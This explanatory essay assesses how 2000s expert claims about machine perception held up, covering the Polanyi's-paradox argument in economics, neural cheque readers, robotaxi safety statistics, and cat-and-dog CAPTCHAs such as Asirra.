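# What experts of the 2000s said AI could never perceive or judge, and how those claims held up

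## The claims, the machines they were made about, and how to score them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people use intelligence for, such as recognising a face or weighing evidence. In the 2000s many specialists thought machines would be unable to do much of this for a long time, and some thought they never would. Computer scientists built a website security test on the assumption that programs could not tell cats from dogs. Economists argued that nobody could program a task whose rules nobody could state. Philosophers argued that a machine would lack common sense or understanding. Early writers on AI safety (the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm) gave reasons to doubt that a machine could learn a concept nobody had managed to define.

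Enough time has passed to check these claims against what machines did next. A fair check has to start with the machines the critics knew, because those machines got their knowledge differently from the ones in use in December 2026.

### AI between 2000 and 2010

The older tradition, Symbolic AI, relied on people to write down the facts and rules that a program used. Its commercial high point came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by applying a long list of if-then rules. One of them, R1, helped configure customers' orders for new computers. By 1986 it was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts. Such a program had no basis for a decision in cases its rules didn't cover. The older critics of AI mostly had Symbolic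 AI in mind.

Programs that worked with photographs already learned from examples, but only in their last step. Researchers first designed features by hand, which are measurements the program takes from an image before it tries to identify anything. A well-known set, SIFT (2004), picks out distinctive points in an image and records the directions in which the brightness changes around each one. A general-purpose learning method then sorted the images by these measurements. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits most of the progress of those years to cleverer features and a better grasp of geometry. Data was also scarce. Caltech 101, a standard collection for comparing programs, held about 9,000 images in 101 categories.

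Neural networks were a minority method in the 2000s. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights. Timothy B. Lee, who took a Princeton course on AI in autumn 2008, recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* the impression that neural networks had become a "backwater". Researchers doubted them partly because large networks needed a great deal of computing time, and many presumed that backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to change each weight, would get stuck on poor solutions. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) adds that rival methods, especially support vector machines, performed better at the time.

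Some of the resistance to neural networks was a matter of principle. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported the result that ended this period. In a prologue to a later reprint, they recalled that a leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper because it offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They wrote that most researchers in the field had assumed a network would never learn to classify natural images just from example images and the names of the objects in them.

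### What it means for a machine to learn

Suppose a greengrocer wants a program that tells ripe melons from unripe ones. A program that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. The greengrocer could write its rules by hand, or cut open a hundred melons, label a description of each "ripe" or "unripe", and let the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. Training on examples that people have labelled is called supervised learning.

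Labels alone cannot settle whether to call a new kind of melon ripe. Suppose a greengrocer describes every melon by three yes-or-no facts: whether it is heavy for its size, yellow underneath, and dull when tapped. That gives 2³ = 8 kinds of melon and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for calling each kind ripe or unripe. After the greengrocer has cut open five of the eight kinds, eight of the 256 rules still fit the results. Any unopened kind is ripe under four of those rules and unripe under the other four.

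The textbook section *Limitations* uses the same sort of count to explain the "no-free-lunch" theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely to be true, no learning method does better or worse than random guessing on cases outside the training examples. A learner therefore needs some basis, called its inductive bias, for preferring one rule over others that fit the same examples. A learner that prefers short rules would pick "dull means ripe" over a rule involving all three facts, as long as the shorter rule fit the five opened melons.

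The true rule is not a random draw from the 256. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks happen to suit it. If so, one fairly general bias can serve for very many tasks. This is the reply to a sceptic who says that if data never suffices, perhaps a person must supply the right bias for each new task, and then the machine has learned very little.

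There was a related worry about size: a model flexible enough to fit anything would surely fit the noise as well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, answers with an example from curve-fitting. A polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵ can wriggle through almost any small set of points. Now train it to minimise

error on the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ. The penalty grows with the power, so high powers are expensive. If the points lie on a line, the cheapest good fit is the line, and the higher terms stay at zero. If the data really is more intricate, the higher terms come into use because they now reduce the error by more than they cost. In Wilson's tests on three problems this penalised polynomial did as well as, or better than, both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data. Wilson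 calls such a preference a soft inductive bias: it rules nothing out and makes some answers dearer than others. His claim is that large neural networks generalise for much the same reason.

The three facts about the melon were hand-designed features, meaning that a person chose them, and that choice affects which rules count as short. *Limitations* shows this by describing the same eight cases in two sets of terms, where a rule that is trivial in one set is complicated in the other. A neural network can instead take the raw sound of the tap. Its inner layers learn from data to compute their own measurements, which may or may not resemble what a greengrocer calls dullness. These measurements are a learned representation.

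Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, said the labour of feature design showed a weakness in the learning algorithms of the day, which could not extract the useful information themselves. They also gave a counting argument for why learned features might distinguish more cases than stored patterns. A program that stores one typical pattern per case needs ten patterns to tell ten cases apart. Ten features that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a program may already know the parts of a combination it has never met. This count is an upper limit on what the features can distinguish. It does not guarantee that training will find good features, and in 2000 few people had seen it do so on photographs.

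### What changed after 2012

The change came from combining an old kind of network with far more data and computing power. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, had started work on ImageNet, which grew to over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on a part of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Support vector machines won the first two years with small gains. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The contest counted an error when the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

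AlexNet's designers did not specify which visual features it should detect. Its first layer learned to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Its last internal layer represented each image as 4,096 numbers, and these numbers were similar for photographs of elephants in different poses even though the pixels did not match. The designers did supply some inductive bias, though none specific to elephants. AlexNet is a convolutional network, whose wiring assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another.

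Within a year or two most of the field had switched to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. After 2018 large language models extended the approach to text. These are deep networks trained to predict the next word of a document, which requires no human labelling because the document already contains the right answer. Developers then usually train them further to follow instructions. The public met these models mainly through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. One model could now translate, summarise and write code without separate training for each job, whereas the systems of 2010 had typically done one thing each.

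### Four strengths of claim and four verdicts

People who say that a machine "can't" do something may mean different things. Most such claims fall into one of four levels of strength, and the melon program can illustrate all four.

| Strength | What the speaker commits to | Invented example from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Not now | Present machines fail. Nothing follows about later ones. | "No program today can pick a ripe melon." |
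| Not without a major advance | Success has to wait for a discovery that nobody has made. | "Picking melons will take a new theory of hearing." |
| Not by this method | One named approach will fail, however much effort goes into it. | "Hand-written rules about pitch will never pick a ripe melon." |
| Not ever | No machine will succeed by any method. | "It takes a human ear, and always will." |

If a phone app in 2014 started picking melons as reliably as the greengrocer, using a neural network trained on recordings of taps, it would overturn the claim "It takes a human ear, and always will." The claim "No program today can pick a ripe melon" would have expired, because it was true when made but no longer is. The claim about hand-written rules would still stand, because the app uses none. Performance could not test the objection "The app picks ripe melons but has no idea what ripeness is,"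 because a thousand more correct melons would neither support nor refute it.

The claim about a new theory of hearing is harder to score. It was true and has expired if the app needed a real discovery, but it is overturned if the app needed only more recordings and a faster chip. AlexNet raises the same difficulty. Understanding AI points out that its design differed little from networks of the 1990s. A well-known 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Yet AlexNet also needed a few new training tricks, and nobody had shown before that such a network would work at that size. Whether that counts as a major advance depends on what a particular critic thought was missing, so scoring each claim requires finding the missing piece the critic named.

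A verdict applies only to the claim. The argument behind it needs to be checked separately, because a false conclusion often rests on several sound observations and one bad step.

### Why the original wording matters

People often drop the hedges when they repeat a claim, and this happened to the optimists of early AI as much as to the pessimists. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon is often quoted as predicting in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the passage and found that Simon went on to say where people would keep their comparative advantage, such as in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings and in some face-to-face services. Another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, flatly denied making a famous forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970.

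A writer can drop the time limit from their own earlier claims. The blog post *AI Took a Different Path Than I Expected* (2025) reviews claims that its author published in 2016. The original said that "at present" universally intelligent agents did not look likely in the near future, "up to 2025", because AI "today still has the following limitations". It then listed those limitations as flat statements, including that AI systems are not creative. Quoted without the introduction, an item from the list reads as a claim about a nearly permanent limit. In 2025 the author described the error as having treated these distinctions as "permanent barriers to capability". The author may have privately believed that in 2016, but the quoted passage does not go that far.

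A hedge should not excuse a claim from assessment either. Suppose a critic writes that computers "currently" cannot do a task because they only follow rules and the task has none. The word "currently" limits the claim, but the reason, if sound, would apply to all computers, including future ones. An assessment of such a claim should consider both the hedge and how broadly the reason applies.

### Which claims count, and what the choice distorts

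A claim qualifies for scoring if it meets four conditions. It must have a date, so that readers can tell which machines it described. The person who made it must have published it or publicly staked something on it, as the designers of a security test do when they rely on programs failing it. That person must have had standing in the field. They must also have given a reason that others can check, because a wrong guess without a reason does not show how an argument went wrong.

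These conditions keep out gossip and invented quotations, but they do not make the sample representative, because people remember striking errors and tend to forget pessimistic predictions that proved correct. Someone who wrote in 2005 that no program would reliably recognise everyday objects within five years was right, but hardly anyone has a reason to quote that prediction now. After the contests of 2010 and 2011, even Li began to wonder whether the critics of ImageNet had been right, which was reasonable given the results at the time.

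Time also biases the results. A claim that machines will never do something can be overturned at any time but never finally confirmed. The share of overturned claims in a collection like this therefore doesn't measure how often experts were wrong in general. Estimating that would require forecasts gathered before anyone knew the outcome, and few exist for the 2000s. There is some evidence of this kind for later years. The blog Planned Obsolescence looked at several ways of measuring whether experts had foreseen the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023, and concluded that most had not.

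## Tasks whose rules nobody can state: reading handwriting and driving in traffic

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) was the best-known account in the 2000s of which work computers could take over. The three economists wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers also came to employ more graduates. Other economists already called this pattern skill-biased technical change, but the name did not explain it. Autor, Levy and Murnane looked for the reason in the separate tasks that make up a job.

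In their terms, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of bookkeeping. A task is nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to turn them into code. To explain how people can do such tasks every day, the economists drew on Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Schooling in the theory of the motor car, for instance, cannot replace a driver's skill. Knowledge that people use but cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, later gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the fact that people's tacit knowledge often exceeds their explicit understanding.

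### The argument of 2003

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A computer only carries out explicit instructions.
2. To write the instructions for a task, a programmer must know the rules by which people do it.
3. In many everyday tasks, people follow rules that they cannot state.
4. So programmers cannot get computers to do those tasks.

The economists' examples were driving a car through city traffic and "deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a personal check", both easy for most adults. They also classed medical diagnosis, legal writing and persuasive argument as nonroutine.

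They hedged their conclusion. Driving and reading handwriting, they wrote, require visual and motor abilities that people cannot "at present" describe in programmable rules, and work that demands flexibility or creativity does not "(yet)" lend itself to computers. The need for explicit instructions "appears a binding constraint" at present. In a footnote, they named pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, as the technology that would loosen this constraint. It was under development, they wrote, but had played little part in the computer revolution of the previous decades. Their evidence was the speech recognition of the day, which could handle words and short phrases but only the most rudimentary conversation.

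As worded, the claim is the weakest kind, "not now", but the reason behind it would apply to any computer, however fast, for as long as people cannot state the rules they follow.

The economists built the same reasoning into a formula for what an economy produces:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computers. Because C and L_R are added together, a computer can replace a routine worker, and as computers get cheaper the pay for routine work falls with their price. Nonroutine labour multiplies that sum, so it becomes more valuable as computers are added. If β = ½ and there are 100 units of nonroutine labour and 100 units of routine labour and computers together, output is √(100 × 100) = 100, and one more unit of nonroutine labour would add about 0.5. If cheap computers raise the routine total to 400, output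 is 200 and an extra unit of nonroutine labour adds about 1, twice as much as before, although nobody's skills have changed. This result depends on C appearing only in the first bracket, which represents the claim that computers do not do nonroutine work.

To test the model, the economists combined official descriptions of US occupations with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, routine work declined and nonroutine work grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. These shifts were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The economists estimated that the model explained 60% of the rise in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Those results are about the computers of that period, so later inventions cannot overturn them. The results hardly covered driving, because the economists thought that computers neither replaced nor much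 helped nonroutine manual work, and largely left it out of the formal model.

### The cheque reader

The handwriting example was already out of date in 2003. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998) described a cheque reader that several US banks had used since June 1996. It read millions of cheques a day.

The amount on an American cheque is written in both figures and words, and the machine read the figures. It first picked out places where the amount might be. It then cut the writing there into candidate pieces in several ways, because handwritten digits often touch. A neural network scored each piece as a possible 0, 1, 2 and so on. AlexNet's design descends from this 1998 network. People had written a grammar of what an amount of money can look like, and the machine chose the best-scoring reading that obeyed it. If no reading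 stood out clearly enough, the cheque went to a clerk.

The network learned to recognise a scrawled 7 from images of digits labelled with the right answers, without anyone writing a rule for it. People can label digits correctly without being able to say how they recognise them, just as a greengrocer can sort melons into ripe and unripe by tapping them without being able to describe the sound.

In the economists' defence, the machine did not read every cheque. Its designers reckoned that it would pay for itself once it could read half of all cheques with an error rate of at most 1%, leaving the rest to people. The scrawl that the economists had in mind was presumably common among the rejects. But if computers could only apply rules that somebody had stated, the machine should have been close to useless on handwriting, and it read enough of it to make money. The claim that computers could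 not read handwriting on cheques therefore counts as overturned, by evidence that already existed when the economists made it.

The economists made this mistake despite help from two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom they thanked for clarifying issues in artificial intelligence. Neural networks were a minority method at the time, even among specialists.

### From a left turn to a taxi service

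Two of the three, Levy and Murnane (2004), returned to the subject a year later in *The New Division of Labor*. They accepted that the boundary between human and computer work "shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do". They expected it to keep moving in the same direction, leaving expert thinking and complex communication as the well-paid work for people. They considered crossing a crowded room to pick an apple out of a bowl, which a four-year-old can do, still an unsolved problem for machines.

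Their driving example became well known. A driver turning left against traffic faces "a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and a policeman, and must judge where each thing is and whether it is a danger. They wrote that putting this knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult", except in highly structured situations, and that computers "cannot easily substitute for humans" in such work. The newspaper columnist John Naughton quotes the passage in his blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* and admits that ten years earlier he too would have thought computers could not drive safely in a crowded city.

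The first public test seemed to support them. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself along some 140 miles of desert track. Fifteen vehicles entered the race, and the best covered less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. The winner was Stanley, a car from Stanford University, whose designers used examples as well as rules to define safe ground. A person drove Stanley over good terrain, and the program treated every patch the car crossed as an example of drivable ground.

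The driverless car of 2005 is weak evidence against the three economists, because it drove a desert course with no oncoming traffic and they had written about city streets. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, counts it against them because it came two years after their paper. He concedes in a footnote, prompted by Levy, that the early cars had a low level of autonomy.

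The race of November 2007 came closer to testing the left turn. DARPA laid out about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base in California, where robots had to obey traffic law among other robots and cars driven by people. In one qualifying test they had to turn across moving traffic. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Boss, relied heavily on hand-written logic for these decisions. Its sensors measured the distance and speed of approaching cars, and the program waited for a long enough gap. Levy and Murnane had made an exception for highly structured situations, and this was still one of them, with no pedestrians and no policeman.

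Google then hired several of the people behind these cars. Naughton, drawing on an article in the *New Yorker*, writes that the company's founders asked the team to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. The founders also chose ten 100-mile routes through the San Francisco Bay Area, each to be completed without the person at the wheel touching the brakes. The team needed a year and a half to complete all ten. By the time the article appeared, Google's cars had covered more than half a million miles without causing an accident, always with a person ready to take over. Sebastian Thrun, the project's leader, estimated that a car left to itself would go about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake, and thought this far too risky for the public.

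Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By July 2026 it was operating in eleven US cities, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Two rivals had to stop after accidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

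### How often robotaxis crash

Two large comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers appeared in 2026. Waymo's own covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers 2021 to 2024. Both leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

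| | Waymo's count | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human comparison | Police records, raised to allow for unreported injuries and weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Police records for the surrounding urban areas, without adjustment |
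| Crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 | 1.28 and 4.06 |
| Overall difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 3% more |

Such comparisons are hard because robotaxi companies must report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never mention. Teoh and colleagues began with 977 incidents involving several companies. They dropped about a quarter because the event was not a crash, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, they read the account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver. They admit the judgement is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as a crash, which makes the robotaxis look worse. Allowing for the margin of error, their estimate is 60% to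 75% fewer crashes than human drivers.

The Austin exception is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over that distance, so the result is almost no evidence either way. The 84% in the table comes from the 21 million miles Waymo has since driven in Austin.

The two studies differ much more on human drivers than on robotaxis. For San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's puts it at 6.71. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for injuries not reported to the police, which it assumes are 32% of the total. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars work. Even against the lower rate, which Waymo did not choose,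 its cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

Critics also object that the benchmark, the average human driver, includes people who are drunk, sleepy or distracted. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car "safe". They consider it legitimate to compare the cars both with how people actually drive and with how well people could drive. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. The second comparison accounts for newer cars but isn't limited to sober drivers.

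Robotaxis also often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also down by 82%. Empty cars still add traffic, and Streetsblog SF cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. At 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. That assumes its passengers would otherwise have gone by car. Those who would have taken a bus or train, which Streetsblog considers much safer, get no such benefit.

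### Intersections and left turns

None of these sources gives a crash rate for left turns alone. The closest measure is crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is among its largest. Waymo reports 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues instead counted crashes in which one car hits another from the side or at an angle, and found a rate 61% below the human one, based on 23 crashes. Among the main crash types, Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, at 48%, and in the IIHS data another driver usually hit the Waymo from behind.

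One study points the other way. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched accidents of automated vehicles with those of human drivers in similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most scenarios but worse at dawn, at dusk and when turning. The data covered only accidents, not turns completed safely, and came from several companies' vehicles at an earlier stage of development. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,437 crashes of automated cars and vans in federal data and found that one vehicle turned across the other's path in only 3% of them. In about 60% of the crashes with the automation on, the automated vehicle was standing still. These shares of crashes do not show how risky any one turn is.

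Turning left without a green arrow remains hard. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes a Waymo that was making this turn when a car struck its passenger side. According to Waymo, the other car had been driving in a bicycle lane, hidden behind a line of cars. People make the same turn badly too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* lists three collisions in which another car turned left into a Waymo's path.

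On this evidence, Levy and Murnane's claim about the left turn and the 2003 remark about city traffic were both true at the time but no longer are.

### The step that failed

The first step of the 2003 argument still holds, since a neural network runs on explicit instructions, nearly all of them multiplications and additions. Polanyi's observation also holds, since people are no better at describing a 7 or a safe gap in traffic than they were in 1966. The step in between, that a programmer must know the rules by which people do the task, was wrong.

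To train a network, a programmer needs a procedure that shows the network an example, compares its answer with the right one, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, moves each weight slightly, and repeats with the next example. Each step is routine in the economists' sense. The programmer never writes the rule for reading a 7, which ends up spread over thousands of weights.

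Boss got around the same problem without learning. People judge a gap in traffic by eye and cannot explain how. Boss used a laser scanner to measure the distance to the oncoming car, then simple arithmetic to work out the time available. Its programmers needed a rule that worked, even if it was not the one human drivers use.

In 2014, two years after AlexNet, Autor stated the failed step in the argument more plainly and with fewer hedges than the three economists had in 2003. He wrote that computers follow procedures "meticulously laid out by programmers" and that before a computer can do a task, a programmer must "first fully understand the sequence of steps". In the same paper, he said that computer scientists were trying to overcome Polanyi's paradox with machines that learn from human examples. If that worked, programmers would not need to understand the steps.

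The old claim still holds for programs made only of rules that people have written down, which never read scrawled handwriting well. The economic model needs a larger correction. Once computers can do nonroutine work, C belongs in the second bracket of the formula as well as the first, and cheaper computers no longer guarantee that nonroutine labour becomes more valuable.

### Human rules or different ones

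Economists then disagreed about why learning machines succeed. Autor argues that the machines infer "the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". On this view, nonroutine tasks had rules all along, and computers have begun to uncover them. Susskind replies that many systems derive rules that do not resemble the human ones at all, so whether people can state their rules was never the right test of what a machine can do.

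The board game Go allows a comparison of the two accounts, because the company DeepMind built one version of its program that learned from people and one that did not. The first, AlphaGo, started from 30 million moves by expert players, and one of its networks learned to predict what an expert would do next. This closely matches Autor's account. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge, where players traditionally avoided playing so early, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. DeepMind reported that the network trained on human moves had put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move despite that estimate because it had also trained by playing against itself and could search ahead.

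AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on expert games, and that network predicted experts' moves better but played worse. Susskind is therefore right about Go, since the program that resembled people less was the stronger player.

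The result does not carry over to every task. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can check for itself whether its moves are good. No such rules determine whether a mark on a cheque is a 1 or a 7. That depends on what the writer meant, and a machine has to learn from people which marks are meant as 7s. The cheque reader had to agree with human readers, as Autor's account suggests, but it did not have to follow the same steps to reach its answers.

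Driving depends on both physical facts, such as whether two cars collide, and human custom, such as what counts as cutting someone up. Krizhevsky, who built AlexNet, later worked with two Waymo researchers on a network that learned to drive from 30 million recorded examples of human driving, which they described in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). Imitation alone did not make the network reliable, because good drivers seldom drift off course and the recordings had few examples of how to recover. The network could drive a real car past a stationary obstacle only after the researchers added made-up examples of a car that had drifted, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

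Susskind instead calls a task "routinisable" if a machine could do it by some routine, whether or not people do it that way, and the set of such tasks changes over time. This avoids the old mistake but is harder to apply in advance. In 2003 anyone could apply the economists' test by asking a worker to explain the job, although the test gave wrong answers. Whether a task is routinisable often becomes clear only when somebody builds the machine. Learned rules are also hard to inspect, as Susskind notes, so engineers can have a system that drives without being able to explain fully how it does so, a problem Polanyi would have recognised.

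### What still limits the machines

Levy and Murnane wrote that computers could not *easily* take over driving, and twenty-two years later that claim still holds. Waymo's driverless cars operate in eleven cities, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the company's safety record comes only from city roads mapped in advance. Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways, and its figures include no appreciable driving in snow. It does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

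The three economists had foreseen this arrangement in another footnote. They credited Herbert Simon with the idea that a machine can often do a task that seems to need flexible vision and movement if people control the surroundings well enough. Choosing the cities and mapping the streets first is a mild form of such control, much weaker than a factory's because Waymo does not control the other drivers.

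When a Waymo meets something it cannot interpret, it can also ask a human agent for more information, and Waymo says this is part of the reason it could expand safely. Clerks did much the same job with the cheques that the automatic reader rejected. An outside audit judged the cars autonomous by industry standards despite the human help, but the crash figures do not show that a machine can drive through a city unaided.

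Unusual situations cause the most conspicuous failures. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) lists reports of Waymos that drove past stopped school buses, into a crime scene and into floodwater. Waymo also recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because cars had driven into construction zones on freeways. Some of these failures may be examples of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Polanyi's paradox gives no reason to expect the school bus failures, because the law on stopping for school buses is an explicit rule that any learner driver can recite. The difficulty must lie in recognising the situation or acting on it in time.

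The 2003 paper called it a fallacy to assume that a machine must reproduce everything a worker does before it can take over the work. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's job although they could neither check a signature nor make conversation. Levy and Murnane describe a repairman who, in June 2003, had to phone a customer for directions because the work order gave the address only as "HOUSE". He blamed a call centre in Costa Rica, but a speech recognition program had taken the order, and it was not yet good enough to understand a street address. The program had replaced the operator who would have written the address down in 1990, even though it did part of the job worse, and the repairman had to get the address himself.

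## Recognising ordinary objects in photographs

In the early 2000s, website owners could keep out automated programs by setting every visitor a task that people could do and computers could not. Spammers used such programs to open thousands of free email accounts a minute. In 1999, when the website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, students at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote programs that voted repeatedly. Each university finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000.

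### The CAPTCHA as a bet

*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and two other computer scientists, presented a theory of programs that can generate and mark tests which most people pass and current computer programs fail. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". One of their designs, which Yahoo used, asked visitors to type a distorted word.

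Von Ahn's group borrowed the theory from cryptography. Cryptographers openly accept that some codes are safe only as long as nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. Similarly, a CAPTCHA is safe only as long as nobody can solve a particular AI problem. The group called an AI problem hard if no current program solved more than a stated share of its cases within a stated time, and if the people working on it agreed that such a program would be hard to find. They also required a proof that anyone whose program passed the test too often could use it to solve the hard problem. The designers would therefore benefit even if a CAPTCHA was broken, because breaking it would mean solving a useful problem in AI.

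Von Ahn and colleagues claimed only that programs could not pass such tests yet. They wrote that nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test people can pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes. They added that researchers had eventually solved most precisely stated AI problems, including chess. By the time the paper appeared, two other researchers had a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time, and von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress.

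Designers of these tests then turned to pictures because they thought seeing in general was harder for computers than reading letters. In one early test, KittenAuth, visitors had to find the three kittens among nine small animals. It had fewer than 100 pictures, so an attacker could label them all by hand.

### Cats, dogs and 1 in 54,000

Microsoft got the large supply of sorted photographs it needed from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for stray animals. Petfinder had over three million photographs of cats and dogs, already sorted by volunteers at animal shelters, and was adding nearly 10,000 a day. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) described a test that showed visitors 12 of these photographs and asked them to pick out the cats. In trials, people succeeded 99.6% of the time and took less than half a minute. The designers estimated that a computer would have at most a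 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision".

The designers thought programs would struggle because the photographs varied so much in background, angle, pose and lighting. Their own attempt at an attack, a classifier that compared how much of each colour a photograph contained, was right 56.9% of the time. They also surveyed the literature and asked vision experts at Microsoft Research. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009) quotes the conclusion that a program would struggle to get more than 60% of the photographs right "without a significant advance in the state of the art". A later contest text, which Hugging Face reproduces, calls the consultation an informal poll.

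The claim was that AI could not do this without a major advance, and it included a number, which makes it unusually easy to check.

A small change in accuracy per photograph had a large effect on the chance of passing Asirra, which required 12 correct answers. A program that guesses at random gets all 12 right with probability (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. One that is right 60% of the time passes with probability 0.6¹², or about 1 in 459. Both chances are much higher than 1 in 54,000.

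The missing factor is probably a second safeguard, which three of the designers described in a patent application, *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009). Each visitor has a "bucket" of tokens. Every answer uses one token, and every correct answer adds five. While the bucket is empty, the site rejects even a correct answer, although that answer still refills the bucket. A program that usually fails will soon empty its bucket, and then needs two correct answers within about five tries to get in.

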